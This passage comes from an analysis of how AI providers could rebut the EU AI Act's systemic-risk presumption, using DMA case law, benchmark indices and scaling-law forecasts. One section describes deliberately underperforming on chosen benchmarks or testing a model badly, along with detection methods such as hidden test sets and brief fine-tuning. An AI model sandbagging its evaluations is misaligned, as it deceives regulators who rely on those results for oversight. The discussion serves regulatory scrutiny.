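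This is still less than certainty. ByteDance objected that the Commission had once written that it needed "convincing" evidence, but the court found that the Commission had applied the right standard. The court added that Article 3(5) does not require evidence that rebuts the presumption once and for all, and that a company need not take excessive or unrealistic steps to gather evidence.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024, as Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU* reported. The case went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) dates the hearing to 12 May 2026.

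At the hearing, ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, a demanding one for escaping designation and an easier one for getting an investigation. The Commission replied that it contains only one. *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the hearing, says ByteDance's position makes some sense, because a company with only one chance to file can hardly know in advance how much evidence it will need. But it says the choice between the readings would probably not change much, because "manifestly" on its own seems to require unmistakably clear evidence.

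Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended on 15 October 2026 that it dismiss the appeal. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) analyses his opinion. Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he explains as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in this context "unfortunate". He also thinks the Commission must open an investigation once a company meets the standard, even though Article 3(5) provides only that it "may".

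The opinion does not bind the judges, and it covers only part of ByteDance's case because the court asked for advice on selected points. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow about four in five such opinions, and a ruling is expected in the coming months. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The standard also has little precedent. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment itself. He thinks the DMA reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority must prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. If the Court of Justice rewrites the test, the AI Office will have little other case law on "manifestly" to rely on.

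### The rebuttals that succeeded

In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies as gatekeepers for 22 services, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek*. The Commission did not designate every service that passed the thresholds.

The Commission accepted three rebuttals at the first stage, without a market investigation. *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (Ribera Martínez, 2024) lists those for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com among the successful rebuttals, and the Wolters Kluwer commentary on the hearing gives Samsung's web browser as an example of outright acceptance. The Commission opened market investigations into four more services, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. It closed all four investigations in February 2024 without designating any of the services, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *Commission closes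 market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*.

The two stages seem to have had different standards. ByteDance told the General Court that the Commission opened investigations when arguments "manifestly" called the presumptions into question, and accepted rebuttals immediately when they "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a company did not meet the requirements. The court did not need to decide whether this distinction was right.

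ByteDance tried to use Bing and Edge as precedents. Microsoft had submitted data showing that Bing had 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. The General Court noted that TikTok, by contrast, was half the size of its main rivals, and that ByteDance had filed no comparable data on its share of the whole sector.

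The evidence behind the other five is less clear. One plausible explanation for Gmail and Outlook.com is that anyone can email a Gmail user from any other service, so Google does not control access to that user. By contrast, a business can reach TikTok's users only through a TikTok account, and the General Court counted this against ByteDance. For iMessage and Microsoft Advertising, the Commission's announcement, as Thurrott quotes it, cites "a thorough assessment of all arguments" and input from stakeholders. The Commission also promises to keep monitoring the four services covered by the announcement in case of substantial changes.

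Some later rebuttals succeeded. In May 2024 the Commission accepted those for two advertising services, X Ads and ByteDance's TikTok Ads. In October 2024, after an investigation, it also decided not to designate X's social network. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) describes two cases that ended in designation. Booking's parent company notified the Commission after reaching the thresholds, while the Commission designated Apple's iPadOS after an investigation even though it had not reached them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can similarly designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

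Opera, a rival browser company, has gone to the General Court to challenge the Commission's decision to accept Microsoft's rebuttal for its services. Competitors of an AI provider might do the same if they found out about an acceptance decision and had the right to sue.

### What carries over to AI models

The most important difference is probably that the AI Act has no investigation stage. Under the DMA, a company whose arguments "manifestly" call a presumption into question only gets an investigation, in which it still has to win. The Commission's AI Act guidelines use the same phrase for rebuttals based on capabilities, so a provider could argue that a high degree of plausibility is enough to end its model's systemic-risk status. The Commission could reply that Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" its case, and that a standard designed for opening an investigation cannot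 justify a full exemption.

Article 3(5) of the DMA also uses the word "demonstrate", and the General Court did not require conclusive proof under it, so the word alone does not settle whether the AI Act requires such proof. But the DMA also explains that arguments fail if they do not manifestly call the presumptions into question. The AI Act instead repeats that the provider has to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, so it could be read more strictly.

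In practice, this matters in doubtful cases. Under the DMA, the Commission could investigate Bing for about five months before deciding. Under the AI Act, when a model looks weak on some tests and strong on others, the Commission formally has to accept or reject the rebuttal based on what the provider has filed, although it can ask questions informally and may be able to test the model itself. A cautious regulator would presumably reject most such rebuttals.

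The rule against late evidence may also apply under the AI Act. In court, ByteDance produced a new calculation in which TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The General Court refused to consider it because ByteDance had not filed it with the Commission. The court also thought the comparison was wrong, since it included services such as YouTube that are not social networks under the DMA. Both laws require the company to present its arguments "with its notification", so an AI provider probably could not rely in court on benchmark results it had left out of its notification.

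The provider would have a better counterargument than ByteDance had, though. The court justified the strict rule partly by the short time the Commission has to designate gatekeepers. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission, so it is harder to see why the Commission should ignore test results that arrive while it is still considering the rebuttal.

The AI Act also has no equivalent of recital 23 of the DMA, under which the Commission should consider only arguments directly related to the thresholds and discard economic ones about market definition or efficiency. An AI provider can therefore raise a wider range of arguments in principle, but this probably won't help it much. A claim that a model makes companies more productive, for example, would fail anyway because it has no bearing on whether the model presents systemic risks. The General Court also read recital 23 generously.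 It accepted arguments without figures and rejected a reading that would have made one of the presumptions impossible to rebut. A provider could use the same reasoning if the Commission refused to consider evidence about capabilities.

The court's reasoning about users who are on several networks applies fairly directly to AI models. A provider might argue that its model makes factual mistakes, or that people can get similar answers from a rival's chatbot. Both are also true of the most advanced models, so they do not distinguish the provider's model from the ones the law targets. The provider needs evidence of a gap between its model and those models.

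The Bing and Edge cases give only a loose idea of how large that gap might have to be. A model just over the threshold is further behind Grok 4 in compute than Bing is behind Google Search in usage. But a search engine's small share of activity is itself evidence that businesses do not depend on it, while a gap in compute is much weaker evidence of a gap in capabilities.

Capabilities are also harder to verify than user numbers. The DMA has an annex on how to count users, but the Commission and ByteDance still disagreed about which business accounts to include. The AI Act has no agreed list of benchmarks for a rebuttal. A provider can choose tests on which its model does badly, or make little effort to get good results from it, and the Commission may not notice unless it runs its own tests. The Commission therefore has good reason to be more suspicious of a low benchmark score than of a low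 user count.

The passage of time, however, tends to help the AI provider's case. TikTok was growing quickly, and the court repeatedly counted this against ByteDance, whereas a released AI model is more likely to fall behind the most advanced ones.

There is no template for AI Act rebuttals, but the DMA's procedural rules offer a model. They require a company to put its arguments in an annex, identify which requirement each one concerns, and explain why the service does not satisfy that requirement despite meeting the threshold. An AI provider could organise its rebuttal the same way, with one part on capabilities and another on risk. Each part should stand on its own, because the General Court upheld ByteDance's designation despite two errors of law by the Commission, whose remaining reasons were enough.

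## A large model behind the frontier: arguing from capabilities

The most likely candidate for a rebuttal is a model that took a large amount of compute to train but isn't among the most capable. Its provider accepts that training exceeded 10^25 FLOP but disputes the legal presumption that the model therefore has high-impact capabilities.

Two models serve here as worked examples, based only on public facts. There is no sign that either model's provider has filed a rebuttal.

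Llama 3.1 405B is the easier case. Meta released it in July 2024, so newer models have had more than two years to overtake it. Its training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to published figures.

Mistral Large 4 is a harder case. The French company Mistral AI opened a preview of it on 6 October 2026 and has not disclosed its training compute. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them per token, so it would cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 34 trillion tokens. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and Mistral achieved half of that, the cluster would reach the threshold in about 24 days. Flagship training runs often last longer, so the model is probably over the threshold, and this example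 assumes it is.

### What goes into the file

The European Commission distinguishes between what a provider should file and what it is "strongly advised" to add. The provider should file benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission advises adding anything else that bears on capabilities, such as:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed them
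- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or audio
- the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once

These details help the Commission judge whether a low score is believable. Meta could supply most of them for Llama 3.1 405B from public documents. The model is dense, handles only text, and can read about 128,000 tokens at once. Meta trained it before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering, which helps explain why it trails the models of 2026. Other details count against a rebuttal, since Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens of carefully filtered data and taught it to call external tools.

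The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and how strongly that amount of compute suggests that the model is among the most advanced. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold, so its rebuttal looks weaker on this point than that of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the same amount of compute produced less capability in 2024 than it does now. Mistral may well have used less compute for Large 4 than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet Large 4 is much better. A large excess over the threshold is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence, but it is a poor guide to an old model's capabilities.

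### Which models are "the most advanced"

A benchmark score supports a rebuttal only when it is compared with other models' scores. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the required level changes as those models improve.

The most capable model is usually overtaken quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In Epoch AI's data on the frontier, 13 models set a new high between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

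The Act's wording suggests that "most advanced" covers a group of models, not just the current leader. It refers to "models" in the plural, and it presumes that every model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which would be odd if only the leader counted. Under that narrower reading, almost no model would have such capabilities, and a provider could improve its case by filing shortly after a rival's release. But neither the Act nor the Commission specifies how large the group is.

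It can also be hard to tell how capable the most advanced models are. The Act's definition excludes models still in development, so these presumably don't raise the standard for comparison, but a model with restricted access might. The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. A provider can compare its model only with models that somebody has tested, so its model may be further behind the frontier than its evidence suggests.

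It is also unclear which capabilities have to match those of the leading models. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Large 4 trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of software development, but scores three times as high as Astra on a test of legal work. If matching the leaders on any single task were enough for high-impact capabilities, hardly any rebuttal could succeed, since most large models are very good at something. The Act is more naturally read as referring to capabilities overall. Even so, a model that matches the leaders at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, would be a poor candidate for rebuttal on this ground, however low its average score.

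### One score from several benchmarks

The most detailed public proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities is one of the Joint Research Centre's six outside studies. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, reduce a model's benchmark results to one number and compare it with a cut-off. The method has five steps:

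1. Choose the benchmarks. They should be widely accepted, diverse and cheap to run, which the authors take to mean no more than about $1,000 or three days of one specialist's work. They should not be saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.
2. Run a wide range of models, strong and weak, on all of them.
3. Standardise the scores. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that benchmarks with different scales become comparable.
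4. Apply principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The authors interpret that combination, the first principal component, as general capability.
5. Pick a reference model that the regulator considers borderline, and use its score as the cut-off.

The authors suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten possible answers, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH-level-5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test models as agents on software and machine-learning work. The authors would use only a subset of each of these two to save money.

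The worked example covers 33 models and only the first four benchmarks. To score a model, the resulting formula multiplies each benchmark result, entered as a fraction of 1, by a weight, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

(2.60 × 0.732) + (3.27 × 0.359) + (2.30 × 0.452) + (1.98 × 0.829) − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

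The published score is 0.52 because it was calculated with unrounded weights. Using GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model gives a cut-off of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B ranks 13th.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 78% | 56% | 57% | 94% | 1.78 |
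| Qwen2.5 72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (the cut-off) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

On these figures, Meta would have a good argument. Its model falls well short of the cut-off, while Qwen2.5 72B exceeds it despite using about a fifth of the compute and staying below the Act's threshold.

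To save effort, the authors also propose testing in tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out immediately. The next tier requires 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass it have to be tested on the expensive agent benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B scores four points below the GPQA-diamond threshold and 0.2 points above the MATH-level-5 threshold. The authors don't make clear whether a model has to miss both thresholds to drop out. They call all these thresholds illustrative.

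### How far the method can be trusted

The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and the next two for 18% and 6%. A single number therefore captures most of the differences, though a provider whose model has an unusual profile could object that the number hides it. The four benchmarks have almost equal weight, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking. Llama 3.1 405B averages 0.59 and GPT-4o averages 0.64.

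Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested how stable the ranking is, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. When they removed one benchmark at a time, tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. With only two benchmarks left, it was between 0.80 and 0.88. Small random errors in the scores made little difference either.

Even if the ranking is stable, a small change in score can reverse the verdict on a model near the cut-off. Mistral Large was 0.05 below it. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three of its 198 questions, would have put the model over. A regulator could reasonably demand a clear margin before accepting a rebuttal, and the Commission's word "manifestly" seems to allow that.

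Systematic errors are a greater danger than random ones. DeepSeek-R1 came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer, yet Epoch AI scores the same model almost 11 points above GPT-4o. Another entry gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, level with o1-preview, which is very unlikely to be correct. Some missing scores were filled in statistically, and this may be one of them.

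They describe the example as a proof of concept with "many known failures", and say that nobody has fully shown what the components mean. They leave aside whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and by July 2025 they already thought that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o.

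The Commission does not appear to have adopted this method or set an official cut-off on any benchmark or index. A provider can still use the method in a rebuttal, but it has to justify its choice of reference model.

### The two models on a current index

A provider filing in late 2026 would want newer data than a table from early 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a natural choice because it covers hundreds of models. According to Epoch AI, the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results, so it can compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

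In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0, with a 90% interval from 124.7 to 130.8. The highest score is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap converts as follows:

(162.5 − 129.0) ÷ 14 ≈ 2.4 years, or about 29 months

This overstates the delay somewhat, because the frontier jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. A more direct measure starts from the first model that clearly matched Llama's score. That was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about 24 months before Claude Fable 5 came out. Either way, Llama 3.1 405B is at least two years behind.

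When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as the research group METR measures it. If that relation still holds, the 33-point gap means that the best models can handle tasks about a hundred times longer than Llama 3.1 405B can.

The gap has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, which has newer scores, gives the model 128 and the best model 173, a difference of 45 points, or more than three years at the recent pace. The model now ranks 169th out of 248. When Meta released it, it ranked second out of 67, two points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap within the margin of error. A rebuttal on this ground would have been hopeless then, so its prospects depend heavily on when the Commission makes the comparison.

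Epoch's September data came out before Mistral Large 4, but an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gives a rough idea of where the model would fall. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Large 4 scores 38 on that index, between DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36 and Kimi K3 at 44. Epoch gives those two models 155.2 and 157.3. If the two indices rank models similarly, Large 4 would score about 156 on Epoch's. This estimate is only an illustration because it relies on just two reference points.

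The table applies four possible cut-offs, all using the September data:

| Possible cut-off | Score needed | Llama 3.1 405B (129) | Mistral Large 4 (about 156) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with GPT-4o as released in May 2024 | 128.8 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Level with o1 | 142.7 | Falls short | Meets it |
| No more than a year behind the best model | 148.5 | Falls short | Meets it |
| Within the best model's 90% interval | 159.3 | Falls short | Falls short |

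Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities only if the cut-off is GPT-4o. The Joint Research Centre example also used GPT-4o as the reference model, but there Llama fell clearly short of it, so the verdict can depend on which tests the index includes. But a model from May 2024 is hardly a defensible standard for "most advanced" in late 2026, and under the three other cut-offs Meta's argument succeeds easily. Even the top of Llama's interval is more than 28 points below the bottom of Claude Fable 5's, a gap that should "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

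Mistral's prospects depend almost entirely on the cut-off. If a model has to be statistically level with the leader, only four models in Epoch's September data have high-impact capabilities, and Large 4 isn't close to being one of them. If a model only has to be within a year of the leader, about 50 models qualify, and Large 4 is well within that group. The date also matters, because the newer top score of 173 raises the one-year cut-off to 159, which puts Large 4 below it. The comparison isn't exact, since Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds results, but it illustrates how little the Commission could rely on a small gap.

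A regulator would probably choose a set of more than four models, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities for dozens. In that case, a rebuttal for Large 4 would most likely fail. Mistral's publicity wouldn't help, since the company claims that the model "pushes the frontier of open-weight performance" and ranks among the top five in the world on a cybersecurity index.

### How a low score can mislead

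Benchmarks can be wrong in either direction, and the errors don't all favour the provider.

Saturated benchmarks make a weak model look closer to the frontier than it is. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B at 85% and the best model at 88%. The figures are 51% and 97% on GPQA-diamond, and 8% and 93% on Cybench, a set of security challenges. A provider that submits results only from familiar tests therefore weakens its case. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, half the benchmarks in their example, may already be saturated or nearly so.

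Contamination has a similar effect. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may remember the answers and score too high. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between those models and closed ones. Meta and Mistral could use this argument, but they would have to explain why their published scores exaggerate what their models can do.

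Weak testing conditions are a bigger worry for the Commission because they make a capable model look harmless. In the Joint Research Centre's example, Llama 3.1 405B scores 36% on GPQA-diamond, compared with 51% in Epoch's results. Using Epoch's figure in the formula raises the model's score from 0.52 to 1.02, just above the cut-off.

But that comparison is unfair, because GPT-4o also does better in Epoch's results. With Epoch's figures on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 for both models, Llama gets 1.13 and GPT-4o gets 1.24. Llama is below the cut-off again, but the gap has shrunk from 0.47 to 0.11. A provider should therefore test its own model and the frontier models in the same way, rather than compare its own results with rivals' published numbers.

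Testing every model under the same conditions can still be unfair, because those conditions may hold one model back far more than the rest. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that, because the method measures only relative differences, agents don't need the best possible scaffolding, just a command line, a Python tool and a good file editor. This is reasonable if a basic set-up holds every model back about equally, but the limit that ruined DeepSeek-R1's score barely affected models that give shorter answers.

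Refusals also distort scores, often those of the strongest models. Tom's Hardware reports that Large 4 scored 82% on one of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. The table marks that the latter two declined some tasks. Both beat Large 4 on the other two tests in the group. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports refusals and fallbacks to a different model in 9% of tasks when it ran Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark.

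In a rebuttal, refusals can lower the frontier score, which makes the provider's model look closer to the frontier. They can also lower the score of the provider's own model if it is tested with its safety filters on. A refusal results from a mitigation, not a lack of ability, and the Commission does not accept mitigations as a ground for exclusion. It would be sensible for a provider to report how often its model refused and, where possible, to test a version without filters.

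### Gains after the first release

Further training can raise a model's capabilities quickly and cheaply. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of its V3 model to reason. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. That 6.6-point gain equals more than five months of progress at the frontier.

A provider can use a figure like this to test how robust its case is. If someone improved Llama 3.1 405B by the same amount, it would score about 136, still 27 points behind Claude Fable 5. The same improvement would bring Large 4 roughly level with Fable 5. Large 4 is already a reasoning model, so the gain would probably be smaller, but according to Tom's Hardware, Mistral said post-training was "still in flight" at the preview. Journal du Net reports that the open-weight version, planned for 27 October, should do even better on benchmarks.

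The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Mistral was still improving its model, so its filing would have to include what it expected the finished version to achieve, not just the preview's scores.

### The provider's interest in a low score

Companies normally want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a provider trying to rebut the presumption of systemic risk benefits from low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways such a provider could cheat. It could make the model worse at the chosen tests, for instance by training it to answer their questions wrongly, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly.

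Their main answer to both is reputation, since customers would see the low scores and conclude that the model was poor. This works when the scores are public, but a rebuttal is a confidential filing, so a provider could advertise one set of results and send the Commission another. This weakens the reputational argument, although the provider would be taking a considerable risk because the Commission can also see the advertised results. For a widely used model, the Commission can also compare the filing with results from independent evaluators.

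The authors also propose banning providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and detecting violations through statistical analysis and whistleblowers. For question-and-answer benchmarks, they would prescribe the exact procedure, including the prompt style and number of runs. They concede that a provider could more easily make an agent underperform, because its results depend on tools and many small choices.

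### What independent testing would add

If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider claims to have used, Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's results take precedence. This catches a provider that misreports its scores but not one that openly uses a poor method, so an independent tester should also try better prompts, more computing time per question and stronger tools.

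An outside tester can also use questions that the provider has never seen. Such hidden test sets have been proposed as a way to reveal both memorised answers and deliberate failure on known questions. If a model does much worse on a public benchmark than on a hidden one of the same difficulty, somebody has probably trained it to fail the public one.

A tester who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it briefly on tasks of the same kind. If its score then rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already or needed little training to acquire it. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient subject for these tests because its weights are public, and many people tested it long before anyone had a reason to argue that it was weak. A closed model lacks that history, so its provider could compensate by paying an outside evaluator to run it alongside two or three frontier models, and by filing the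 average scores together with full records of the runs, including failed attempts and refusals.

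## A model not yet trained and a model long on the market

A provider may have to notify the Commission, and file any rebuttal, before it has a finished model to benchmark. The provider of an old model may have excellent evidence that the model has fallen behind newer ones, but no obvious occasion to file it.

### Filing before training ends

For an unfinished model, the European Commission accepts predicted benchmark results as evidence, "for example based on scaling analyses".

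The advantage of filing early is that the provider never has to meet the systemic-risk duties if the Commission accepts the rebuttal before training passes the threshold. But a provider that has signed the Code of Practice must approve a framework for managing systemic risk within four weeks of notifying the Commission, possibly months before it has a model (final text, reproduced in Zacherl, 2025).

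It is less clear which frontier the Commission would use for comparison, since an untrained model has no capabilities at the time of notification. The most natural solution is to compare the forecast for the finished model with the best models available on the filing date. This puts the provider at a disadvantage because it ignores any progress made before the model's release. If training and testing take nine months, the frontier will rise by about ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent pace. The provider could add a comparison with the expected frontier at release, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

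### How developers forecast a benchmark score

A developer first trains a series of small models with the recipe it plans to use for the large one. It measures each model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The developer fits a formula, called a scaling law, to that curve and extends it to the planned compute.

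Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the usual two-step method. The developer uses compute to predict an intermediate measure, such as the probability the model assigns to correct answers, and then uses that measure to predict the benchmark score. The paper instead proposes a formula that predicts the score directly from compute, and reports that it works on several popular benchmarks.

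Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula for the second step:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here y is the benchmark score and x is perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. The developer chooses a, b and c to fit the small models' results.

Forecasting a model's scores from those of smaller models works only if the smaller models' scores follow a trend that continues. On difficult benchmarks, small models often score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. Some abilities also appear abruptly at larger sizes, and a forecast from small models would miss them.

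### How accurate the forecasts are

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. As models grew, scores on the other tasks fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also affect the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores improved steadily in one research group's experiments but not in another's, where the test had fewer answer choices and other details differed. Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers have to check whether a scaling law holds in their own setting, though they accept that better methods might solve some of these problems.

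Other studies are more encouraging. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts were reliable when the largest of the smaller runs used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The relative error then levelled off at around 10%. The paper limits this result to the models and benchmark it tested. By the same rule, a planned model of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would need a test run of 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a little over five days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation. A developer planning a model of that size can afford this, but because of the two-week limit for filing, it would have to finish the test run before committing to the full budget.

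*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its scores so far in training. It reports an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. A provider that files before the main training run starts has no scores from that run, so it could not use the method in the same way.

The most useful error figures for a rebuttal come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Their solution to near-zero scores is to help the small models. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measure how much its score rises. In simplified form, they fit this formula:

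score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version also allows for a minimum score and a maximum below 100%. To forecast the large model's unaided score, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the new method forecast that score to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it used models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Underestimates like these should worry a regulator most, because the finished model scored about twice as high as forecast.

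Across Delphi and four other model families, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. On Delphi, with help from a stronger model, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. The average rose to 10.2 when the researchers used only the original training run for each amount of compute. A provider should therefore repeat its small training runs.

These results are an imperfect guide to a model above the threshold. The largest Delphi model used a hundredth of the threshold's 10^25 FLOP, and the Delphi tests covered only pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change scores substantially even when pre-training compute stays the same. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models with similar pre-training compute reach after such training. That range would be more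 useful in a rebuttal than a forecast for the base model, because the Commission needs to know how capable the finished model could become.

Performance is also hard to forecast for new designs. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or benchmark results from many existing models. A developer trying a new architecture may have neither.

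### A forecast with its error band

Suppose a company plans a model of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is an invented example. From its small runs and its plans for later training, the company forecasts that the finished model will score 68% on MMLU-Pro, 38% on GPQA-diamond, 40% on MATH-level-5 and 80% on HumanEval. With the weights that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the combined score is:

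(2.60 × 0.68) + (3.27 × 0.38) + (2.30 × 0.40) + (1.98 × 0.80) − 5.25 ≈ 0.26

The cut-off is 0.99 if the reference model is GPT-4o, and 3.11 if it is the stronger o3-mini. The company has to show that its model would stay below the cut-off even if the forecast is too low. In the worst case, all four benchmark forecasts are too low by the same amount. The weights add up to 10.15, so if each forecast is 4.3 percentage points too low, the actual combined score will be higher than forecast by 10.15 × 0.043, or about 0.44.

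| Error on each benchmark | Origin of the figure in van Adrichem and colleagues | Top of the band | Below GPT-4o (0.99)? | Below o3-mini (3.11)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 points | Median with hints | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 6.6 points | Largest error on Delphi, with a stronger model's help | 0.93 | Barely | Yes |
| 10.2 points | Average on Delphi with single runs | 1.30 | No | Yes |
| 21 points | Median for a standard scaling law | 2.38 | No | Yes |

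The choice of reference model matters more here than the forecasting method. If the Commission uses GPT-4o, the company needs a very good forecast, but with o3-mini even a poor one would do.

The band is only a rough guide, because the errors come from different benchmarks and mostly much smaller models. A median error also means that half of the forecasts missed by more. But if the four errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and an error of 4.3 points on each would typically move the combined score by only about 0.22. The company shouldn't rely on this, because all four forecasts come from the same small runs and could easily be wrong in the same direction.

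The filing should therefore include the small runs' results, the fitted formula and the training planned after the main run. Ideally, it would also include what the same method predicted for the provider's earlier models and how those models scored. A provider that has never trained a large model can't supply that record, so it would need a wider margin. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal but the finished model does much better than forecast, the provider will probably have to notify again.

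### A model that falls behind after notification

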